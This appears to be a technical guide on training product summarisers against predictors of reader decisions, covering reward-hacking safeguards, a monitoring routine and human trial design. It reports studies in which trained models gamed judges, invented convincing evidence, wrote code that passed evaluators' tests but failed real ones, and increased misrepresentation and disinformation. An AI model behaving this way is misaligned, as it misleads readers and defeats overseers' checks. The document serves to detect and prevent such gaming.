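| Trained on the full reward | 419 tokens | 59.3% |

The length penalty did harm only when it was the whole reward. The summariser trained on the full reward, which included the same penalty, gave the best result. The median length fell to 139 tokens, even though the penalty treats all lengths below 512 the same. RLPF's summaries also ended up well under their target. A length penalty can evidently shorten summaries more than its formula requires, so it is worth checking that the shorter summaries haven't lost information.

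#### Taking away the reward for a trivial strategy

The summariser could also game Cao and Xie's comparison of predictions by copying the last part of the solver's working. This helps predict the next few sentences but omits earlier results that the solver will need later. Cao and Xie prevented this by giving weight only to words that could be predicted better from the full working than from its ending alone.

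Laban and colleagues' second model filled 33% of the blanks without a summary, so they similarly subtracted that baseline from every score. The subtraction cancels when training compares summaries of one article, but Cao and Xie's weights can change which summary scores higher. For product summaries, a developer could apply Cao and Xie's idea by giving more weight to readers' questions that a generic blurb doesn't answer.

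#### Rules

*The Summary Loop* also used fixed rules. A summary lost 2 points if it repeated a three-word sequence, failed to end properly or followed a frame such as the "talks with" pattern. The main score was five times the share of extra blanks filled, plus a fluency score, usually between 0 and 1. Losing 2 points therefore cancelled the benefit of filling 40% more of the blanks, about as many as a human-written summary filled. After training, 2% to 5% of summaries broke each rule.

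Rules like these take very little compute to run, but each one covers only a pattern that someone has already noticed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one worthless pattern, their policy learned another.

### Several judges in place of one

If one predictor overrates a phrase by accident, another may not. An ensemble scores each summary with several judges and lowers the reward when they disagree, for instance by subtracting their standard deviation from their average:

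$$r=\bar r-\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_m)$$

Suppose three predictors give the plain kettle summary 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, and a more unusual one 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. The unusual summary has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.72. With λ at 1, the penalty for disagreement lowers its reward to 0.56 and the plain summary's to 0.70, so the plain summary gets the higher reward. But if all three predictors give a flattering summary about 0.91, the penalty barely lowers its reward. Ono and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduced gaming, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that policies still exploited features that every member overrated. The five networks in HD-RL's predictor probably share many mistakes, since they use the same frozen model's representations and were trained on data from the same people.

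Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble of three reward models with a single one on the Reddit posts. For a fair comparison, they made the three models smaller so that their total size was similar to the single model's. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the larger reward model scored above a human-written one. Its last row is for their own method, described below.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
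|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 |
| One reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 |
| Three smaller reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 |
| Advantage sign robustness | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 |

The ensemble did worse than the single model with all four policies. Small members may be part of the problem, although using larger ones didn't fix it for Pythia 1B. The ensemble beat the single model both times on a second set of tasks, which used general instructions. An ensemble is therefore worth testing but isn't a safe default for summaries, and the developer has to train and run every member.

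#### Dropping part of the reward at random

Yang and colleagues get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single judge. At each training step, their method removes 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at random and scores the answers on the rest, so no shortcut is rewarded every time. All the answers to one question are scored on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them. The judge still marks everything in one call, so the method adds no judging compute.

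| Criteria dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

These are the held-out judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Training without dropout and keeping the best checkpoint would have produced a better model, on both sets of questions, than training with dropout to the end. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't check checkpoints often enough to find the best one.

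Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria measure much the same thing and the method drops each with a probability of 50%, it drops all three together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the held-out score further. For summaries, dropout could be applied in the same way to a reward built from many questions, such as the 20 student answers in the Language Bottleneck work, but not to a reward based on a single predicted decision.

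### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

SignCert-PO, a method from Ono and colleagues, estimates how easily the sign of each summary's advantage could flip, and gives less weight to summaries whose sign is doubtful. This matters because a wrong sign can train the policy to repeat a bad summary.

Many reward models turn a text into a long list of numbers, h, and then into a score through a final set of weights. Within a group of summaries, each advantage A_j is the score minus the group average. The smallest change to the final weights that would flip its sign is

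$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where h̄ is the group's average list and the denominator measures how far summary j lies from it. The policy then learns from a corrected advantage:

$$\tilde A_j=\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j$$

Two kettle summaries might both score 0.4 above their group's average. One lies at a distance of 2 from the rest of the group, so its Δ is 0.2. The other is much more unusual, at a distance of 8, so its Δ is 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the ordinary summary keeps half its advantage, +0.2, but the unusual one gets −0.4, so training discourages it. Both have the same lead under the reward model, but a small error in the final weights would be enough to erase the unusual summary's lead.

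The gain was largest for Pythia 1B, whose win rate rose from 21.0% to 60.0%. For the 3B Qwen model, the difference was within the variation between runs. The 1.5B Qwen model showed no gain, while a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3% on it. The method helped most when the reward model had little preference data, which is the usual situation for a new product. With Pythia 1B, the method ended with better summaries than ordinary training produced at its peak, so it did more than imitate early stopping. A training step took about 7.5 seconds with or without the method.

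The results warrant some caution because they rest on a model's preferences, which Ono and colleagues also used to choose the settings for every method. In the Pythia 1B runs, the chosen ε was high enough to reverse the sign of 40% of the updates. A developer without a trusted judge would have to choose that share some other way. The method also requires the reward model's internal numbers, so it can't be used with a commercial predictor that returns only text or probabilities.

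### Rewarding support from the source

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Roit and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters, and rewarded the policy with the logarithm of the probability that each summary followed from its news article. Three raters then checked each of 100 summaries.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% |
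| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Covers what matters, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% |

The summaries did improve, including in qualities that the reward didn't measure. But the entailment model could detect almost no remaining problems in them, while people still found problems in more than 40%.

The policy achieved part of its gain by leaving information out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one. An entailment reward does not penalise omission. A summary of kettle reviews can score well without mentioning the lids, as long as each sentence it does contain, such as "Reviewers love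 how fast the kettle boils", follows from the reviews. The reward works best alongside one that depends on what readers need to know.

Ling and colleagues later tried to reduce invented content by having GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of their model's speech summaries and training the model on those choices. On a set of recorded meetings, the average quality score rose from 5.75 to 6.26 out of 7, and the repetition and invention became less frequent. GPT-4.1 also gave those scores, so they partly measure how well the model had learned GPT-4.1's preferences, and a different judge should evaluate models trained this way.

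### Freezing the judge or retraining it

Laban and colleagues kept their judges fixed throughout training because letting them learn "could enable the models to coordinate and cheat", though they didn't test judges that learn. The danger is greatest when the judge is trained only to read the policy's summaries successfully, since both models then score better if they develop a shared code. PLUS trained its summariser and reward model together and still produced summaries that GPT-4o could use, perhaps because the reward model also had to match real users' choices.

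Freezing the judge has the opposite drawback, because the summariser can exploit a mistake in it for the whole run. The judge's strength may matter more when it can't be corrected. When Ling and colleagues used the text version of their own small model as the teacher, scores fell below the starting model's on two of three test sets. Using GPT-4o as the teacher raised scores on all three. They attribute the difference to gaming, which they consider more common with small teachers.

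Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, retrained the judge on outside opinions as the policy changed. Their expert wrote a detailed review of a text and then gave it a score. The judge began as a copy of the policy's own starting model, and fine-tuning taught it to reproduce the expert's reviews. Training then went round a loop:

1. The policy trains against the judge for a few hundred steps.
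2. The expert reviews a fresh sample of the policy's latest texts.
3. The judge learns from those reviews, and the policy resumes training against the updated judge.

The expert was a model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, and the tasks were writing short stories and research plans. Training directly on the expert's scores, with around 100,000 reviews, raised story scores by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton treated that as the maximum gain and measured how much of it cheaper methods recovered.

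For stories, a judge that was only prompted recovered 8% of the gain before quality fell. Rewriting its instructions using the expert's feedback raised this to 35% with a fiftieth of the reviews. Fine-tuning the judge recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer reviews than direct training, and the full gain with 3 times fewer. For research plans, rewriting the instructions was no better than the original prompt, but fine-tuning recovered the full gain with a tenth of the reviews.

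The written comments mattered more than the scores. With a judge that learned only to predict scores, from as many reviews as the most heavily trained judge, quality fell within 200 steps after every update. When Ye and Benton gave the judge only the comments, the policy did as well as when the judge had both. Written reasons may make a judge less likely to rely on an accidental feature such as length. The equivalent for a predictor of reader decisions would be to ask people why they chose as they did and train the predictor on their reasons as well as their choices.

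This is still a lot of work for real people. The lightest version began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update, which at ten minutes a review means 500 hours before training starts and 250 hours per update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and real experts might disagree with one another more than a single model does with itself. The job is simpler in one respect, because in their experiments with prompted judges, picking texts at random worked at least as well as picking those on which the judge was least certain or disagreed most with the expert.

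### A monitoring routine

The intervals below are starting points taken from these experiments, none of which used a predictor of human decisions about summaries.

1. **Before training**, set aside a few hundred sources and have the starting policy summarise them. Record the predictor's score, the held-out judge's score, the share of unsupported claims, the loss of score after paraphrasing and the frequency of features such as praise, verdicts and stock openings. Later readings mean little without these.
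2. **At every step**, log the average reward, the spread of rewards within groups, the KL divergence, the summary length and the number of broken rules. Save a sample of summaries with the step, the source and the score. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches records of this kind for the onset of gaming, and a person can search them too.
3. **Every 10 to 20 steps**, recount the features and run the held-out judge on the reserved sources. Every 50 to 100 steps, rerun the paraphrase and claim checks and collect some readers' decisions. Ye and Benton used 100 expert reviews per check when they needed to detect a decline.
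4. **Stop** if a suspicious pattern becomes clearly more common. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 outputs every 10 steps and required a rise of at least 5 percentage points over the starting level at two checks in a row. For summaries, the count should cover those that contain the pattern and that the predictor rates far above the held-out judge. Stop too if the held-out score falls at two successive checks while the reward rises, or if readers' results drop by more than their normal variation.
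5. **Go back** to the last checkpoint from before the decline, and correct the predictor or the reward before continuing. Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse the damage by further training, even with a better judge.
6. **Keep** the checkpoint with the best held-out and human results, even if a later one has a higher reward. The best of 30 noisy checks will look better than it is, so compare the three or four leading checkpoints again on new sources, with new readers and a judge that played no part in deciding when to stop.

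## When readers choose as predicted and are worse off

The safeguards described so far are mostly meant to catch mistakes in the predictor, but an accurate predictor can also train the policy to behave harmfully. If shoppers buy more kettles after reading a glowing summary, a policy rewarded for predicted purchases will learn to write glowing summaries. Real sales will then match the predictions, even though more buyers end up with kettles with leaking lids.

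### Judge error and reader error

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) R* measures what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. R^human is the verdict of people with limited time, and R^train is the automatic score that replaces their verdict during training. The gap between the training score and the real goal then has two parts:

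$$R^{\text{train}}-R^{*}=\underbrace{(R^{\text{train}}-R^{\text{human}})}_{\text{judge error}}+\underbrace{(R^{\text{human}}-R^{*})}_{\text{reader error}}$$

Suppose the predictor expects 80% of shoppers to find a kettle summary helpful. In fact 70% do, and only 40% would still think so after a year with the kettle. The score is 40 points too high, with 10 points from judge error and 30 from reader error. Fitting the predictor to more human decisions can remove the 10 points but not the 30, because those decisions include the readers' mistake. A more accurate predictor might even increase reader error, since the policy could learn more reliably which phrases sway people.

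Showing summaries to a few readers will reveal judge error, because the readers won't choose the texts the predictor expected. It won't reveal reader error unless the developer also finds out whether those choices turned out well.

HD-RL rewards the summariser when readers decide correctly, so a reader's mistake lowers the reward, whereas the same mistake can raise a reward based on preference or persuasion.

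### Training on an audience's favourites

El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write about products, election candidates and news articles, using the texts that a simulated audience liked best. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the characters' reasons for their choices. Each task used 1,024 real items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

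The trained policies then competed against their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked all the texts for problems. According to the abstract, sales rose by 6.3% and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation rose by 188.6%.

These gains and harms are on different scales. A 7.5% gain means the trained policy won 57.5% of its contests instead of 50%, whereas the harms are relative increases from low starting rates. The two sales figures also come from different training runs. The table shows some of the runs, with each gain next to the harm from the same run.

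| Task and model | Training | Gain in win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Favourites only | +6.3 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Favourites only | +0.1 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
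| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024. GPT-4o ran the check three times, with similar results. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation is about three more flagged sales pitches, and the rate did not change after training in two of the three checks. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for Qwen's social media posts than for Llama's sales pitches.

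Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while their disinformation rate fell by 29%, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation, with almost no gain in sales. When El and Zou repeated the work with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't.

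#### What the checks counted

The disinformation check covered only figures that were missing from the source, as when a post changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The misrepresentation check was broader and covered any pitch likely to count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. In one example, the trained policy described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

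Neither check would reliably catch a text that misleads by emphasis. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that chat models with a persuasive goal used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and often added caveats to the books without a sponsor. Outright fabrication rose by only 3 points. In the kettle example, a developer who checks only for false claims would miss a summary with four sentences on boiling speed and half a sentence on the lids.

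#### The test with people

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The win rate in simulation was almost the same, at 55.9%, so on average the simulated customers correctly predicted which model's pitches people would favour.

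El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person judged about 24 pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks. The study also can't show that anyone was worse off, because nobody bought a product or found out whether a pitch was true. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so most of the model's advantage probably came from something other than misrepresentation. El and Zou add that real users, unlike simulated ones, may know enough about a subject to punish invented claims.

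### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues could measure reader error directly because their tasks had known right answers. In the reading task, a policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which of two answers was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

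The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
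|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made people approve more outputs but barely changed how many were correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

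The trained policy invented more convincing evidence for its answers, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' tests. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program.

The programming reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. Most of the problem was therefore reader error, which a better imitation of the evaluators wouldn't have solved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often.

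#### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the policy usually couldn't have answered the reading questions. Training had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In repeated runs, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

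Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they used the newer model but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference between the original experiment and the rerun.

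Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they reran only one of the three settings. The programming result is less doubtful but still has problems, since training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, because people don't have time to check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the original study greatly overstates the effect.

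The disagreement matters for summaries because hiding the source from the judge is a design flaw in the reading task, but it realistically models a shopper who reads only the summary. A predictor that reads the reviews may therefore be worse at predicting shoppers' choices, while one that sees only the summary can't reward it for matching the reviews. Giving the policy the full reviews at least makes an honest summary possible, but something other than the predicted choice has to reward honesty.

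Other experiments show that the choice of goal affects honesty. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) trained bargaining agents to maximise their own gains. The agents became better bargainers and less honest, although deception wasn't part of the reward and training penalised moving away from the starting model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared business-directed with honesty-directed training. In one of its models, the deception rate was 21% before training, 23% to 25% after business-directed training and 17% to 18% after honesty-directed training. The paper calls these differences directional evidence only.

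### Rating the text after its consequences

In ordinary feedback, people rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so advice that makes them too optimistic earns a better rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reducing this error with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), which simulates the outcome before collecting the rating.

In simplified notation, let z be what a reader believes after reading, s the true state of the world, and U(s, z) the value to the reader of acting on those beliefs in that state. The value the reader expects now and the value expected in hindsight are

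$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(s\mid z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s)}[U(s,z)]$$

Here b is the reader's estimate of the state of the world, and the text can influence that estimate. P comes from a separate model of the world that doesn't take the text as input.

Suppose a shopper gains $10 from a kettle that works and loses $50 on one that leaks. After the glowing summary she thinks 5% of lids leak, so she expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = $7 and buys. The real rate is 20%, so the purchase is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 50 = −$2 on average. After the plain summary she doesn't buy, so she gains and loses nothing. The glowing summary would therefore score higher than the plain one if rated immediately, by $7 to $0, but lower if rated in hindsight.

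#### How the training worked

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise customers about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer couldn't.

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked two chatbots for advice.
2. After each conversation, the customer chose one of the products or none.
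3. For RLHS only, the simulation then revealed whether the chosen product met the requirement.
4. The customer said which chatbot had given better service, and training favoured that chatbot's answers.

The customer and the simulated world were both Llama 3.1 70B, and each task used 10,000 training comparisons. Liang and colleagues scored each customer's actual outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

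In simulation, Llama 2 7B trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was +0.18.

#### Results with people

In the human study, 200 people each worked through one of ten shopping scenarios with a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. They chose a product or none, then rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot a second time, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

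| | Immediate-rating training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who used only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. On the later measures, one chatbot's customers did far worse. This is clearer evidence of reader error than El and Zou's because Liang and colleagues measured each choice and its result.

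An inaccurate judge also doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a separate study with 30 people per scenario, the simulated customer preferred the same chatbot as the majority in all ten scenarios, and its decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But matching ten majority votes is an easy test, and the scenarios came from the training set. Participants in the main study also had an assigned requirement and no money at stake, and the chatbot's replies were prepared in advance.

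#### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated world doesn't have to be perfect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting the facts to match those mistakes. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much smaller Llama 2 7B, average utility in one comparison fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

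That argument covers lies about an outcome, but the policy still influences which outcome the simulator has to predict. If the simulator wrongly predicts that glass kettles never break, a policy can earn reward by steering shoppers towards them without making a false claim. The experiments didn't test this kind of mistake much, because the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature, which is easier than predicting how long a lid will last.

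The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step, and γ is the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, the possible error is 8.1 times the range of monthly rewards when N is 1, and about 0.7 times when N is 24. A simulation that ends after a month would miss nearly all the lids that fail by month six.

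Hindsight can also fail to reveal the alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers qualified, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so nothing in the simulated outcome revealed the overpayment. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything about all the options, which would expose such omissions but requires far more knowledge of the world. This weakness is serious for a summariser because summarising consists mostly of leaving things out.

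### Is a chosen text a useful one?

Some people would object to a developer correcting for readers' choices at all. Readers usually know their own purposes better than a developer does. A shopper who needs a kettle for one summer may sensibly buy one that leaks after six months, and an outcome score that counts every leak as a failure would train the policy to discourage her from buying it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people with different preferences and attitudes to risk can value the same outcome differently. Their experiments avoided this difficulty by giving every customer a stated requirement.

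Whoever defines a good outcome can also build their own values into the definition. El and Zou counted populist language as a harm, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling. A voter who prefers a populist speech may be expressing an opinion rather than making a mistake, and a developer can't tell which from a list of product features. An advantage of using choice as the measure is that the developer doesn't have to decide what is good for other people.

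The case for scoring outcomes is that a choice is good evidence of what people want only if they know what they are choosing. A summary controls much of what its readers know, so a policy rewarded for their choices can raise its score by leaving them worse informed. Optimisation also weakens this evidence. In Liang and colleagues' study, first ratings were significantly correlated with utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. Readers' choices may therefore be a poor guide among texts that a policy has optimised to win them, even if they are a reasonable guide among ordinary texts.

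These positions differ less than they seem to, because a rating in hindsight is still the reader's own judgment. The shopper who returns a leaking kettle is overruling her earlier choice herself. A developer can respect her preferences by asking what she needs before she reads the summary, then scoring the outcome against that need.

The case is harder when the text changes what the reader wants. El and Zou warn that models which learn to produce appealing messages may also shape the preferences people use to judge those messages. Suppose a shopper wants a durable kettle, but a summary persuades her that looks matter more. She buys a stylish one and is pleased with it even though the lid leaks. The summary succeeds if judged by her choice or her rating in hindsight, but fails if judged by the need she stated beforehand. It may have manipulated her or helped her discover what she liked, and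 none of the three measures shows which.

For product summaries, the dispute is easier to settle in practice. The reward should depend on the outcome when learning the facts would change a reader's choice. For example, knowing the leak rate would change the choice of someone who wants a kettle to last. On matters where the facts wouldn't change the choice, such as tone, layout or how much detail to include, the reader's choice is good evidence and often the only evidence available.

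## Testing the trained summariser on people

After training, a developer may have a high reward and a good score from the held-out judge but still not know whether the summaries help readers choose better. A randomised trial can test this if it measures what readers decide or learn. Asking whether they like the summaries isn't enough, because the summariser may have learned to exploit their preferences.

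### Four groups of readers

In a trial of product summaries, each participant would be given a need, such as a kettle that lasts for years, and decide whether to buy each of several products. The summariser should not have seen any of these products in training. Before the trial, the developer would determine the right decision for each product, using evidence such as return rates rather than either model's opinion.

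The developer then randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups, which differ in what people read before deciding. Hypothetical results show what each group is for.

| What participants read | Correct decisions | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Name and price only | 50% | 10 seconds |
| Untrained policy's summary | 55% | 40 seconds |
| Trained policy's summary | 64% | 40 seconds |
| All the reviews | 70% | 6 minutes |

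Here training added 9 points. Compared with having no text, the full reviews raised readers' scores by 20 points, and the trained summaries raised them by 14 in a ninth of the time. The group with no text was needed to tell whether training made the summaries helpful or only stopped them from misleading readers. If that group had also scored 64%, the same as readers of the trained summaries, the untrained summaries would have been lowering scores and training would only have undone the damage. The HD-RL trial by Shu and colleagues had no comparable group.

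Each person should stay in one group throughout. Switching people between groups would reduce how many people the test needs, but a shopper who learns about leaking lids from one summary may look for similar faults in every later product. The developer should also report how many people in each group quit, since more will give up when reading 200 reviews than when reading a paragraph.

Hsu and Tan (2021) ran a similar trial in *Decision-Focused Summarization*. Their method, DecSum, picks sentences from a restaurant's first ten reviews so that a model reading only those sentences predicts almost the same future rating as it would from all ten reviews. It also favours sentences that cover the range of opinion and don't repeat one another. Participants read summaries of about 50 tokens for two restaurants in the same city with equal ratings so far, and guessed which would have the higher rating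 after 50 reviews. Those later ratings always differed by at least one star.

The trial used 200 pairs of restaurants and four ways of choosing sentences, including picking them at random. Only people who read DecSum's summaries did significantly better than chance, although this doesn't prove DecSum beat each of the other methods. Its summaries scored lower than the other methods' on automatic measures of grammar and coherence, so a rater who judged the writing might have rejected the summaries that helped most.

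Hsu and Tan considered including a group that would read the full reviews, but dropped it because people in a pilot found ten reviews overwhelming. Participants given 200 kettle reviews would have to skim, as real shoppers do, so the trial should let them stop when they like and record how long they read.

If no decision has a right answer, the trial can measure knowledge gained, as Soós and colleagues did in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They collected about 50,000 multiple-choice answers from almost 5,000 people to test a system that simplifies technical writing. The simplified text still helped when participants couldn't look back at it, so it helped them remember as well as find answers. Participants also found the task easier with the simplified text, whether or not their accuracy improved. A trial should therefore record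 ease and preference, but keep them separate from the main result.

### How many decisions the trial needs

To tell two accuracies p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent decisions. Here α is the accepted risk of finding a difference that isn't real, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real one. With α at 5% and power at 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. To tell 55% from 64%, roughly the gap between HD-RL and its nearest rival, the calculation is

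$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.2475+0.2304)}{0.09^2}\approx 460$$

Several decisions by one person aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. If each person makes m decisions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the developer multiplies n by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If each participant makes 11 decisions, about the average in the HD-RL trial, and decisions by the same participant have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.5, to about 690 decisions per group.

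| Decisions per person | Correlation | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 460 | 460 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 690 | 63 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 1,380 | 126 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1,130 | 38 |

The correlation is a guess until a pilot measures it, and the table shows that a wrong guess can double the number of people needed. Asking each person for more decisions reduces that number but also tires them.

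Decisions about the same product are also correlated. A trial with six products could collect thousands of decisions and still leave the developer unsure about a seventh, so it is better to use many products with a few decisions on each. The analysis can allow for both kinds of correlation with a mixed model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_{\text{group}}+u_{\text{person}}+v_{\text{product}}$$

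The term u represents how good a judge each person is, and v represents how easy each product is. Shu and colleagues used this kind of model and added a term for practice, since people may improve as they go.

Four groups allow six comparisons, and testing them all raises the risk of a false result. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison in advance, trained against untrained summaries. If the developer wants to compare the trained summaries with all three other groups, dividing the 5% risk by three raises the requirement from 460 independent decisions to about 620. Small effects require many more, with about 4,100 independent decisions per group needed to tell 60% from 63%.

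### Why ratings can't replace results

Several experiments that measured both ratings and results show that it is unsafe to test a summariser only by asking people which summary they found more useful. Ratings are appealing because each one takes a reader a few seconds and doesn't require a right answer.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 pictures of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI, right in 75% of cases, gave a recommendation. For the 65 people in the main group, the explanation was a list of ingredients that the AI had recognised in one half of the session, and four similar meals in the other half.

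Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%), trusted them more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%), but the lists were worse at helping them notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar meals. When it was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation, at 81% with the lists and 78% with the similar meals.

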